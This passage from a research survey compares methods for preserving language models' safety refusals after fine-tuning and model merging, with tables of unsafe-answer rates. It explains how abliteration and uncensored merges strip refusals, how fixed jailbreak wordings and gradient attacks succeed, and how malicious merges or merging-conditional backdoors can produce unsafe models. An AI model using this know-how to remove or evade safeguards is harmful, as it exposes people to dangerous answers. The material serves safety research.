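which is never negative. In the two-parameter example, V is (2, 0), and an update of (−1, 0) does nothing except reduce refusal. Its ρ is 1, the highest possible value, so it passes the test. The test really flags layers whose updates lie mostly outside the directions in which alignment changed the model, whether or not they lost any refusals.

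SafeMERGE can still work because it mixes safety training into about half of the adapted layers, and perhaps almost any half would do. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would have tested this. Djuhera and colleagues instead compared the cosine test with Euclidean distance, which measures the size of a difference as well as its direction. On Llama 3.1 tuned for GSM8K, the cosine test gave a maths score of 78.5 and 8.8% unsafe answers, while Euclidean distance gave 42.1 and 17.4%. But 42.1 is far below the 73.8 the model scored before any maths training, so something besides the choice of layers probably went wrong in that run.

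### How many safety examples the safe model needs

The safety examples come from a public dataset by Bianchi and colleagues. Djuhera and colleagues tried four sample sizes and kept the safest model each time. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers the safe models gave to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, before merging.

| Safety examples | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
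| None | 5.0 | 11.3 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 500 examples. With 2,500, the Qwen models became less safe again, perhaps because ten passes through the data were too many. The same safe model can be reused for every later fine-tuning of the same aligned model, so the user collects the examples only once.

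### Comparing harmful-data and data-free methods on the same models

*SafeMERGE* is one of the few papers that compare both families of methods on the same models and tasks. SafeInstruct (called SafeInstr in the Safe LoRA paper) uses unsafe prompts with safe answers, RESTA uses harmful answers, and Safe LoRA needs no examples. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on the task and the second is the percentage of answers to DirectHarm prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe. PubMedQA is a set of biomedical questions. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

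| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 2, PubMedQA | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 57.1 / 5.8 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
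| Llama 3.1, PubMedQA | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 78.5 / 11.8 | 75.7 / 10.3 | 78.3 / 16.7 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2, PubMedQA | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 80.0 / 12.5 | 75.8 / 18.5 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
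| Qwen2.5, PubMedQA | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 79.2 / 13.1 | 74.2 / 15.7 | 79.1 / 17.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |
| Average | 60.7 / 12.2 | 70.3 / 23.2 | 70.3 / 12.0 | 62.4 / 13.4 | 71.0 / 16.4 | 71.0 / 8.9 |

The most informative comparison is between Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, because they use the same test and differ mainly in how they treat the layers it flags. Their average accuracy was the same, but Safe LoRA left nearly twice as many unsafe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tuned each method's threshold separately in these experiments. They also ran twelve experiments with the same thresholds for both methods, fine-tuning the same four models on three telecommunications datasets. In these, SafeMERGE averaged 9.5% unsafe answers and Safe LoRA 14.6%, and SafeMERGE was also slightly more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that training on unsafe prompts with safe answers adds something that the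 vendor's weights don't supply.

SafeMERGE's average lead over Safe LoRA was larger on models that were less safe before fine-tuning. The lead was 2.7 points on Llama 2, which gave 5.0% unsafe answers before fine-tuning. It rose to 7.0 points on Llama 3.1, 7.7 on Qwen2.5 and 12.6 on Qwen2. Safe LoRA, like averaging, has no source of new refusals. On both Qwen models, its rate of unsafe answers stayed above the original model's, while SafeMERGE's fell below it.

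Harmful data helped some methods more than others. RESTA was a little safer than Safe LoRA on average, but it removed most of what the models had learned in fine-tuning. On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5 fell from 77.0 to 56.3, close to its score of 54.6 before fine-tuning. Averaging with the aligned model, the data-free method from Farn and colleagues, was nearly as safe as RESTA (14.1% unsafe answers) and considerably more accurate (67.0 on average).

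### How far to trust the comparison

Djuhera and colleagues ran and tuned every baseline themselves, which probably put RESTA at the greatest disadvantage. They couldn't get its original training data, so they built the harm vector from other public datasets. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5 and found 0.5 best, so the best value may be higher than any they tried. RESTA's poor result is therefore only weak evidence about the version that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, which lost little accuracy.

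The comparison is fairer to SafeInstruct, which used the same source of safety examples as SafeMERGE. It became safer on DirectHarm with every increase in sample size, up to the 2,500 examples used in the table. More examples might have narrowed the gap, but would have lengthened fine-tuning. The number of examples it needs also varies a lot between datasets. On one of the telecommunications tasks, just ten safety examples cut Llama 3.1's unsafe answers from 17.5% to 9.8%, close to SafeMERGE's 8.5%.

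Djuhera and colleagues also used the test prompts to choose settings, because neither DirectHarm nor HEx-PHI, the other safety test, has a separate validation set. As a check, they set aside 20% of the data for one model and task, and arrived at a threshold of about 0.7. They report that scores on the rest were consistent with the main results, but don't give those scores. Small differences in the table could also be due to chance. For example, Llama 2 gave 12.5% unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning on PubMedQA and 26.0% when the data included 100 safety examples. The safety examples are unlikely to have doubled the rate of unsafe answers, so single runs can evidently vary by many points. SafeMERGE's lead over Safe LoRA is easier to believe because it appears in all 20 experiments.

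A second judge, ShieldGemma, never differed from Llama Guard 3 by more than 1.3 points, which is very close for two separate judges. Both may flag too much, since Ma and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 does.

The evidence on side effects is thinner. Instruction-following and general-knowledge scores hardly changed under any of the defences, but Llama 2's MMLU score was 23.6 before fine-tuning, no better than guessing among four options, so it couldn't reveal a loss of knowledge. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, a likely side effect of merging in a model trained only to refuse unsafe prompts. They also left out jailbreaks because they were studying accidental damage, not attacks. Ma and colleagues later ran adaptive tests on a variant of SafeMERGE (see "Adaptive tests and a data-free projection (2026)").

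## Adaptive tests and a data-free projection (2026)

Most of the safety scores so far come from static tests. In August 2026, Ma and colleagues published SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark that also tests merged models adaptively, and found that the two kinds of test can give sharply different results. The same paper introduces SubSafe-Merge, a data-free method that uses an abliterated model to find and remove one kind of damage to refusals.

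### Static scores of 120 merges

Ma and colleagues start from three aligned models: Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They merge each one with either a copy fine-tuned on maths problems or a public uncensored version of the same model. With four merging methods and five values of λ from 0.2 to 1, this gives 120 merges. The table shows the lowest and highest static ASR (in percent) in each group on the 400 HarmBench prompts. An answer counts as harmful only if both judges flag it.

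| Aligned model | Unmerged | Maths merges | Uncensored merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.5 | 8.3–18.0 | 24.2–61.0 |
| Llama | 17.0 | 6.0–8.3 | 17.7–55.0 |
| Mistral | 48.3 | 50.0–66.5 | 50.7–65.2 |

Merging in a maths expert never raised the ASR of Qwen or Llama, but it raised Mistral's about as much as merging in an uncensored model did. Ma and colleagues infer that merging in a harmless expert weakens the safety of weakly aligned models but not strongly aligned ones. That is plausible, but Mistral is the only weakly aligned model in the study.

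The maths merges of Qwen and Llama probably aren't safer than the originals, despite their lower scores. Ma and colleagues trace most of the drop to requests for copyrighted text. In a check of those requests, the two judges flagged 21% of the answers, while HarmBench's own test for verbatim copying flagged none.

The four merging methods never differed by more than 3.5 points at the same λ, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the task vector, not the method. But each merge adds only one expert, so the methods have little room to differ. With a single expert, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same formula, and TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve. *LED-Merging* combined two experts with an aligned Llama 3, and the HarmBench ASR varied by 18 points even among the general-purpose methods.

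### The same merges under attack

For the adaptive test, Ma and colleagues ran an automated gradient-based attack on 50 of the 400 prompts, chosen at random. The table compares static and adaptive ASR on those 50, in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. All merges use task arithmetic.

| Model | Qwen: static | Adaptive | Llama: static | Adaptive | Mistral: static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
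| Unmerged | 24 | 48 (35–61) | 20 | 22 (13–35) | 50 | 50 (37–63) |
| Maths, λ = 0.2 | 24 | 38 (26–52) | 8 | 6 (2–16) | 54 | 58 (44–71) |
| Maths, λ = 0.6 | 10 | 28 (17–42) | 6 | 12 (6–24) | 64 | 54 (40–67) |
| Maths, λ = 1 | 12 | 36 (24–50) | 4 | 10 (4–21) | 58 | 56 (42–69) |
| Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 52 | 54 (40–67) | 30 | 34 (22–48) | 58 | 68 (54–79) |

At λ = 0.6, the maths merges of Qwen and Llama look equally safe in the static test, where they differ by two prompts out of 50. Under attack, the Qwen merge gave more than twice as many harmful answers. The two intervals overlap, but Qwen's ASR is well above Llama's in every row. The evidence that static tests overstate Qwen's safety is stronger, because it compares the same prompts with and without the attack. Eight requests failed when asked plainly but succeeded under attack, and none did the reverse (p = 0.008). A longer run of the attack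 raised the Qwen merge's ASR to 40% and left Llama's at 12%.

Ma and colleagues decided in advance to report a general gap between static and adaptive scores only if it averaged more than 15 points. It averaged 20 on Qwen, 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, so they dropped the general claim and concluded instead that static scores don't predict robustness.

A test that needed less compute showed an even larger difference. Ma and colleagues put each of the 50 requests to the models in six fixed wordings, most of them well-known public jailbreaks, and scored the answer that looked least like a refusal. The next table compares the ASR on this test with the static ASR on all 400 prompts. The merges again use maths at λ = 0.6, except for the Llama range, which covers its representative maths merges.

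| Aligned model | Unmerged: static | Six wordings | Maths merge: static | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5 | 76 | 10.0 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 | – | 7.7 | 22–24 |

Gemma is the safest model by its static score and one of the least safe by its adaptive score. But the six wordings don't change in response to the model, so the test is hardly adaptive. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen merge, one wording alone succeeded 74% of the time. A fixed list of prompts that included some jailbreaks could therefore have exposed most of the weakness, which the usual static tests miss because their requests are so plain.

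The gradient-based attack succeeded only 4% of the time on the Gemma merge, while the six wordings succeeded 60% of the time. A low score on one attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, for Llama as well as Gemma.

The aligned Qwen and Gemma models were already easy to jailbreak before the maths merges, and the merged models inherited the problem. The larger Qwen did get worse after merging, by eight answers out of 50. For an ordinary expert, the choice of aligned model seems to matter more for jailbreaks than anything about the merge. But merging an uncensored model into Phi-4-mini raised its ASR under the six wordings from 16% to 72%.

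### How SubSafe-Merge works

SubSafe-Merge needs the aligned model, an abliterated version of it and the experts. For each layer, Ma and colleagues subtract the abliterated weights from the aligned ones. They then apply singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns and ranks them by size. The top k patterns (eight by default) give the output directions along which the two models differ most. These directions form the columns of a matrix U and span the safety subspace. The method removes the part of each expert's task vector that lies in this subspace:

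$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(I - UU^\top)\,\tau_i$$

This is the projection that gave the ideal merge, (2, 3), in the earlier two-parameter example, and the opposite of Safe LoRA's.

As a check, Ma and colleagues removed the top safety direction from Qwen itself. Its static ASR rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K and MMLU scores fell by one point each. Removing the direction therefore weakened refusals but had little effect on the abilities these two benchmarks measure.

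For the main experiment, they merged the uncensored models at λ = 0.6, with and without the projection. All figures are percentages.

| Aligned model | Unmerged: static / adaptive | Plain merge: static / adaptive | GSM8K | Projected merge: static / adaptive | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.5 / 48 | 46.0 / 54 | 80 | 18.2 / 36 | 80 |
| Llama | 17.0 / 22 | 30.7 / 34 | 69 | 18.0 / 16 | 71 |
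| Mistral | 48.3 / 50 | 59.0 / 68 | 49 | 48.0 / 66 | 49 |

On all three models, the projection brought the static ASR back to where it was before merging. It didn't help with jailbreaks that already worked on the aligned model. Under the six wordings, Qwen's ASR was 76% both before merging and after the projected merge.

The unchanged GSM8K scores are less impressive than they look, because the uncensored models add no new skill to the merge. They are abliterated versions of the aligned models, made by the same recipe as the models that define the safety subspace. About 99% of their task vector (by the sum of its squared entries) lies inside that subspace. Projecting this part away leaves almost nothing to merge, so the result is nearly the original aligned model. A more informative test would use an expert that had learned something useful and also lost refusals along the directions in this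 subspace.

Ma and colleagues have indirect evidence that the projection spares real skills. They measured the same overlap for Qwen models tuned on maths, code, medicine, finance and law, and it was about 0.001 each time. This is roughly what one would expect by chance, since eight random directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs, as in Llama 3.1 8B, capture about 0.002 of a typical change.

But if only a thousandth of an ordinary expert's task vector lies in the subspace, projection barely changes the merge. The maths expert for Mistral has an overlap of 0.0012, and merging it raised Mistral's static ASR from 48% to about 65%. Ma and colleagues don't report what projection does to this merge, but it probably can't reverse much of that increase. SubSafe-Merge therefore looks least useful for the problem that first motivated this research, where someone merges an expert for a harmless purpose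 and accidentally weakens the model's refusals.

### What the projection misses

Ma and colleagues tested several other models that weaken Qwen's refusals. Each row of the table shows a task-arithmetic merge at λ = 0.6. Qwen's static ASR before merging was about 20%.

| Model merged into Qwen | Overlap with subspace | Plain merge: static ASR (%) | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, same recipe | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
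| Abliterated, different recipe | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Decensored by fine-tuning | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

The projection fails most clearly on the model decensored by fine-tuning. That model answered 63% of the harmful prompts before merging, yet its overlap makes it look as harmless as a maths expert. Under the gradient-based attack, its merge scored 62% without the projection and 60% with it. The Alpaca model, an ordinary instruction fine-tune, did less damage, but the projection repaired none of it.

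Overlap is also a poor way to screen models before a merge. Ma and colleagues surveyed six public uncensored versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Five answered between 42% and 68% of the harmful prompts, and their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. The sixth had lost hardly any refusals, but its overlap of 0.003 was higher than that of two of those five, so no threshold could separate it from all five.

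*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) got better results by combining a weight signal with a comparison of the models' internal activations. Their combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. The weight signal flagged too many harmless edits when used alone, and the activation signal missed models that had lost refusals along several directions. Measuring activations requires running prompts through the model, so this audit isn't weights-only.

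Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing a suspect model directly with harmful prompts is a more sensitive screen than overlap. This test requires only unsafe prompts and a judge. The merged model needs testing too, because a malicious contributor can make individually safe models merge into an unsafe one, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that audits before merging are insufficient.

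### The harmful prompts behind an abliterated model

SubSafe-Merge needs an abliterated model, and whoever made that model probably used harmful prompts. Ma and colleagues don't name the exact model from which they estimated Qwen's safety subspace, but they say that huihui-ai's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* follows the same recipe. The model cards for that model and its first version, *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated*, refer readers to Labonne's tutorial on the technique, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024).

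The tutorial uses up to 256 harmful instructions from a public collection and as many harmless ones. Comparing the model's internal responses to the two sets gives a refusal direction, which the recipe removes from the weights. The cards don't list huihui-ai's prompts, but the technique needs some. Singular value decomposition then recovers from the weights roughly the refusal direction found with those prompts. SubSafe-Merge therefore depends indirectly on unsafe prompts, though not on harmful answers. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) gives a similar caveat about its data-free method, which merges vision models.

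This history also explains why the safety subspace looks so simple. In the five models that Ma and colleagues profiled, the largest singular value was 69 to 96 times the second largest, and on Qwen one direction worked as well as eight. They take this as a sign that safety is effectively one-dimensional. But an edit that removes one direction will leave a difference with one main direction, however many directions safety training used, and the model decensored by fine-tuning suggests that it used more than one.

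Using someone else's abliterated model also carries practical risks. A good one may not exist for a newer model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that removing a single direction left the refusals of Gemma 4 31B intact, although a different technique removed them. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), which examines how removing refusals affects other behaviour, reports that a public abliterated Gemma came with a different chat template from the original, so the researchers had to discard a whole run. A different template wouldn't affect the subtraction of weights, but it could distort a comparison of refusal rates.

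### SafeMERGE without its safe model

Ma and colleagues also ran a version of SafeMERGE on the merge of Qwen and the uncensored model. This version flags layers by their overlap with the same safety subspace. It then sets the update in each flagged layer to zero, which returns that layer to the aligned model, instead of blending in a safety-tuned model. The experiment therefore compares two data-free methods, and Ma and colleagues leave a comparison with data-dependent ones to future work.

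The two methods scored almost the same on static ASR (16.5% for zeroing and 18.2% for projection), on the six wordings (74% and 76%) and on GSM8K (81 and 80). Zeroing affected the same 57 of Qwen's 339 weight arrays at every threshold tried. Labonne's recipe edits the embedding and two matrices in each of this Qwen model's 28 transformer blocks, which also makes 57. Zeroing those changes probably restored the aligned model, and projection came close to doing so, which would explain the similar scores.

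The gradient-based attack gave different results, with an ASR of 24% after zeroing, 36% after projection and 48% for the unmerged model. Ma and colleagues note that the difference between the two methods isn't statistically significant, and suspect that zeroing makes the attack harder to run. But if zeroing restored the aligned model, then practically the same weights scored 24% in one run and 48% in another. Differences of 10 or 20 points on this 50-prompt test would then mean little, including the apparent improvement from 48% to 36% with SubSafe-Merge. The gap between Qwen and Llama is more credible because it appears in every row and under the six wordings. Utility scores also varied by chance. The three thresholds produced the same merge, but it scored 79, 81 or 83 on GSM8K.

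### Later work with harmful data

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use harmful prompts directly. Their method, SPECTRA, finds the refusal direction r by comparing the aligned model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It then strengthens that direction in a fine-tuned model's weights W:

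$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

Π keeps only the outputs most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. SubSafe-Merge can only remove changes along the refusal direction. SPECTRA amplifies whatever refusal signal the fine-tuned model still has, so it might also compensate for damage outside that direction.

Static tests can miss vulnerabilities that adaptive tests find. A medical version of Llama 2 chat answered none of 100 fixed prompts harmfully, but the gradient-based attack succeeded 31% of the time. A simpler form of SPECTRA, without Π, cut the ASR to 4% when it used the aligned model's refusal direction, but only to 25% when it used the fine-tuned model's own.

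The damage that SubSafe-Merge missed in the Alpaca test also seems easy to repair with a little data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples restored refusals even after a harmless fine-tune on 5,000 samples, with little loss of utility. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, starting each answer with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%. The fine-tuned model could evidently still recognise harmful requests and had mainly lost the tendency to refuse them. In another version of the experiment, the apology cut the ASR only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

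These repairs concern fine-tuned models, and merges may respond differently. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present *SafeTune*, a software library that runs many repair methods on the same fine-tuned models with shared prompts and judges, which would make results much easier to compare across papers. They also note that researchers disagree about whether safety and skill occupy separable parts of the weights, as projection methods assume. For merges, *CoMerge* (2026) compares data-free and data-driven methods on several safety tests, including HarmBench, but its baselines are general merging methods such as TIES and don't include the defences built to preserve refusals.

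## What the methods cost and which harms they cover

Most of these defences take little computing time compared with training a model. They differ more in the data and models users must obtain. The table below lists those requirements, except the experts and any judge model. It includes *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later method related to RESTA. EnchTable also trains a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers and subtracts it, but it keeps that training approximately linear in the weights and scales the resulting vector layer by layer before adding it.

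| Method | Harmful data | Models needed | Work done once | Work for each new merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | 100 unsafe prompts with harmful answers | Aligned | Train an unsafe copy | Add the vector |
| Safety Arithmetic | About 388 unsafe prompts with harmful answers | A model to train the unsafe copy from | Train an unsafe copy | Subtract the vector, then steer activations whenever the model runs |
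| SafePatching | 500 unsafe prompts with harmful answers | Aligned | None | Train two copies and score weights with gradients |
| SOMF | Unsafe prompts, each with a safe and a harmful answer | Aligned | None | Train a mask |
| Coefficient search | 1,000 unsafe prompts with refusals | Aligned, and an uncensored model to write the prompts | Generate the unsafe prompts | Generate 1,000 domain pairs and run 100 search steps |
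| Safe LoRA | None | Aligned, pretrained base | Compute one matrix per layer | Test layers and project some |
| MergeAlign | None | Aligned, pretrained base | Subtract one model from the other | Add the vectors |
| Averaging with the aligned model | None | Aligned | None | Try nine values of λ |
| LED-Merging | Unsafe prompts with answers (kind and number not reported) | Aligned, pretrained base | Score weights for safety with gradients | Score weights for the new skill with gradients |
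| SafeMERGE | 100 to 2,500 unsafe prompts with safe answers | Aligned, pretrained base | Train a safe copy | Test layers and blend some |
| EnchTable | 1,000 unsafe prompts with harmful answers | Aligned, pretrained base | Train an unsafe copy | Scale and add the vector |
| SubSafe-Merge | None | Aligned, abliterated | Decompose the difference between them | Project each expert |

"None" in the second column refers only to making the merge, not to testing it or tuning its settings.

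The aligned model matters as much as the data. When Wu and colleagues built EnchTable's vector from the pretrained base, 72.7% of their code model's answers were still unsafe, compared with 2.9% when they used the aligned model.

### Running times and memory

Few of the papers give running times, and those that do time different steps on different hardware. Safe LoRA's projection takes about nine milliseconds per layer. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera and colleagues train on eight A100 graphics processors but can run the merge itself on an ordinary CPU. They estimate that its cost grows in proportion to the number of LoRA parameters, which they put at 0.5% to 1% of the model. Their settings imply far fewer. On Llama 2 they adapt 64 matrices at rank 8, which gives

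$$64 \times 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) \approx 4.2\ \text{million}$$

parameters, or about 0.06% of the model. Stored at two bytes each, a safe update takes up roughly 8 MB, while a full copy of the model takes up more than 13 GB. (The estimate leaves out the matrix C, which requires the full weights of the aligned model and its base, but the user only has to compute that once.)

EnchTable needs more memory. Wu and colleagues used one H800 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. To fit the version that trains only the feed-forward layers, they had to skip the first 12 and last 12 layers, which leaves eight of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. They didn't test models larger than 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power.

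The version that changes both attention and feed-forward layers took a reported 395 seconds. Preference training with DPO on 20,000 examples took 18,112 seconds with all weights trained and 9,210 with LoRA. The difference in total processor time is even larger, because DPO ran on four processors.

### Ten merges from one aligned model

To merge the same aligned model with each of ten experts, a team would have to search for merging coefficients ten times. One search took Hammoud and colleagues about 45 minutes on four A100s, or about three GPU-hours. With EnchTable, the team could make the safety vector once and reuse it. Wu and colleagues report a single figure of 395 seconds for making and adding the vector, so ten merges would take between one and ten times that long.

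| Method | Processor-hours for ten merges | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on every model, all weights | 201 | H800 |
| Coefficient search, repeated ten times | 30 | A100 |
| EnchTable, vector reused | 0.1 to 1.1 | H800 |

The H800 is the faster processor, but not by enough to explain a gap of at least 27 times between the last two rows. The vector takes less compute even for a single merge.

Counting operations gives a similar result. Each candidate in the search has to predict the answers to 2,000 questions. If a "step" means one candidate, 100 steps require 200,000 scored answers per merge, or two million for ten merges. If it means a batch of six, ten merges require 12 million. The smaller number is more likely, since 600 candidates in 45 minutes would leave only 18 processor-seconds to build and score each one. EnchTable's training goes through 1,000 examples four times, for a total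 of 4,000, although training on an example takes several times as much computation as scoring one. Each merge then requires singular value decompositions of the expert's weight changes. With attention layers only, that means 128 matrices per merge on Llama 3 8B, or 1,280 for ten merges, plus 128 for the safety vector.

The search could probably run with much less compute. Cutting each dataset to 200 pairs or stopping after 50 steps hardly changed its results. Doing both would reduce the number of scored answers to a tenth, but Hammoud and colleagues didn't try that.

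Tuning EnchTable's settings can also cancel out part of its advantage. The reviewers who accepted the paper warned that this could take a lot of computation. On the code model, the share of unsafe answers fell below that of Llama 3 8B Instruct only when the scaling factor was between 0.1 (the default) and 0.14. To check one value on the paper's four safety sets, a user has to build a merged model and generate about 4,700 answers, which may well take longer than making the vector.

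Reusing one safe copy across experts also saves training when the data is milder. The safest SafeInstruct models had 2,500 safety examples mixed into their training data. Doing this for ten experts, with six passes through the data as on GSM8K, means processing 150,000 extra examples. Training SafeMERGE's safe copy means processing at most 10,000 if the user settles on 1,000 examples and ten passes, or 41,000 if they train on all four of the paper's sample sizes to find the best one. With only two passes, as on PubMedQA, mixing adds 50,000 examples across the ten experts, and most of the difference disappears.

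Lowering λ requires the fewest resources of any option. Ma and colleagues report that SubSafe-Merge balanced safety and skill better than lowering λ did, but their comparison used uncensored models. These have no new skill to lose, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary expert models.

### Which harms the prompts cover

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the test prompts. When Wu and colleagues applied RESTA to a medical model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.3% to 10.8% on one set of prompts, SALAD-Bench, but rose from 11.8% to 42.5% on another, CatQA.

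These sets divide harm in different ways. BeaverTails has 14 categories, and CatQA has 11, each with five subcategories. HarmfulQA has 1,960 questions on 10 topics with 98 subtopics, and SORRY-Bench has 44 categories. DangerousQA is much cruder, with 200 questions written to be racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic or harmful. HarmBench, HEx-PHI and AdvBench also mix different kinds of harm. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which few people would consider as serious as requests for help with a weapon.

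Researchers usually report one percentage for a whole prompt set, so a merged model could stop refusing most prompts in one category with little effect on the score. Reporting results by category wouldn't always help, because some categories have few prompts. SORRY-Bench has ten per category, so a model that refused all ten could still have a true failure rate of about 25% in that category. With CatQA's 50 prompts per category, the figure is about 6%.

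Language coverage is worse. BeaverTails is mostly English, and so are the other sets in their usual form. The best multilingual evidence is RESTA's partial success on the Vietnamese translation of CatQA. Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on a Japanese reasoning model, where unsafe answers to DangerousQA fell from 62.8% to 12.0%. They measured the model's skills on Japanese benchmarks but don't mention translating the harmful questions, so the result may show only that a Japanese model refuses harmful questions asked in English.

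### Do the guiding and test data overlap?

The data used to guide each method overlaps with the test data for RESTA on CatQA and for the coefficient search on BeaverTails, so those scores are weak evidence of how the methods handle other kinds of harm.

EnchTable keeps its safety data more separate from its test data. Wu and colleagues made its vector from BeaverTails and tested it on six other datasets. Some indirect overlap is possible because SALAD-Bench draws partly on existing datasets. SafeMERGE's safety examples and test prompts also came from different sources. Nobody outside the LED-Merging team can check whether its safety data and test data overlap.

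Overlap can also come from tuning a method's settings on the test prompts, as Djuhera and colleagues did with SafeMERGE. Scores obtained this way are probably a little better than a user would get on new prompts. Not all relevant earlier work did this, although *SafeMERGE* says it did. Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone, and Bhardwaj and colleagues kept RESTA's coefficient fixed.

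Data-free methods don't avoid this problem entirely. A vendor may have trained its aligned model on prompts very similar to the public tests, and a merge that uses the vendor's weights would then score better on those tests. Outsiders usually can't check whether this happened.

### Conditions that few papers test

Hazra and colleagues measured over-refusal for Safety Arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues measured it for SafePatching and for RESTA, which they used as a baseline. The papers that introduced RESTA, the coefficient search, MergeAlign, LED-Merging, SafeMERGE and EnchTable include no such measurement, so some of the safety they report could come from models refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

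The safety tests also use only single requests, even though people often lead up to a harmful request over several turns. The closest to an exception is a test in which Wu and colleagues attacked EnchTable with a method that rewrites its request for up to 20 rounds. The attack almost never succeeded, but they counted it as failed if the answer contained any phrase from a list that includes "However" and "do not", which also appear in many harmful answers.

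Reasoning models have had little attention beyond EnchTable's Japanese model and the merge in which LED-Merging served as a baseline. The largest merge with a published safety score for its defence is LED-Merging's, at 13 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues went up to 14 billion, but only to measure the damage from an ordinary merge. The training and decomposition steps would take more compute on larger models, and nobody has shown whether the defences would work as well on them.

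### Mixing the data or merging the models

Anyone who has safety examples could skip merging and add them to the ordinary training data. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for three goals: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Mixing trains one model on all the data, while merging trains a separate model for each goal and then combines their weights. With merging, a user can change the balance between the goals later without retraining. The paper tests three ways of mixing data and twelve existing merging methods on ten preference datasets and two model families.

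Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better overall. Their method, RESM, gained 2% to 5% over data mixing and 1% to 3% over earlier merging methods, so those earlier methods must have a smaller lead over mixing, and some may have none. RESM decomposes each task vector into its main patterns, reduces the influence of models whose changes look like noise, and keeps a different number of patterns in each layer. Its gain over mixing is in the balance of all three goals, so it doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful answers. Another drawback of merging is that noise from the preference data accumulated and did more damage to the result as Yang and colleagues went from three models to twelve. They regard earlier work on merging for safety across languages as preliminary.

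TeleQnA, one of the telecommunications tasks in *SafeMERGE*, allows a more direct safety comparison because both approaches used 1,000 examples from the same source. Averaged over four models, 11.3% of answers were unsafe when the examples were mixed into the training data, and 9.2% were unsafe with SafeMERGE. Accuracy was 64.5% and 64.9%, respectively. However, the mixed-in examples went through training five times and those for the safe copy apparently ten, so the extra training alone could explain the two-point gap. On this evidence, the main advantage of merging is that the same safe copy can be reused for the next expert.

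### Holding harmful answers and unsafe models

Storing harmful answers is a nuisance, but many of those used in these papers are already public. Wu and colleagues, for instance, took all 1,000 of theirs from BeaverTails. A model trained on harmful answers is a bigger concern. When Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers to HarmfulQA to reproduce RESTA, its rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm rose from 11.3% to 95.5%. Training on AdvBench raised it only to 64.5%, so the choice of data strongly affects how dangerous the model becomes.

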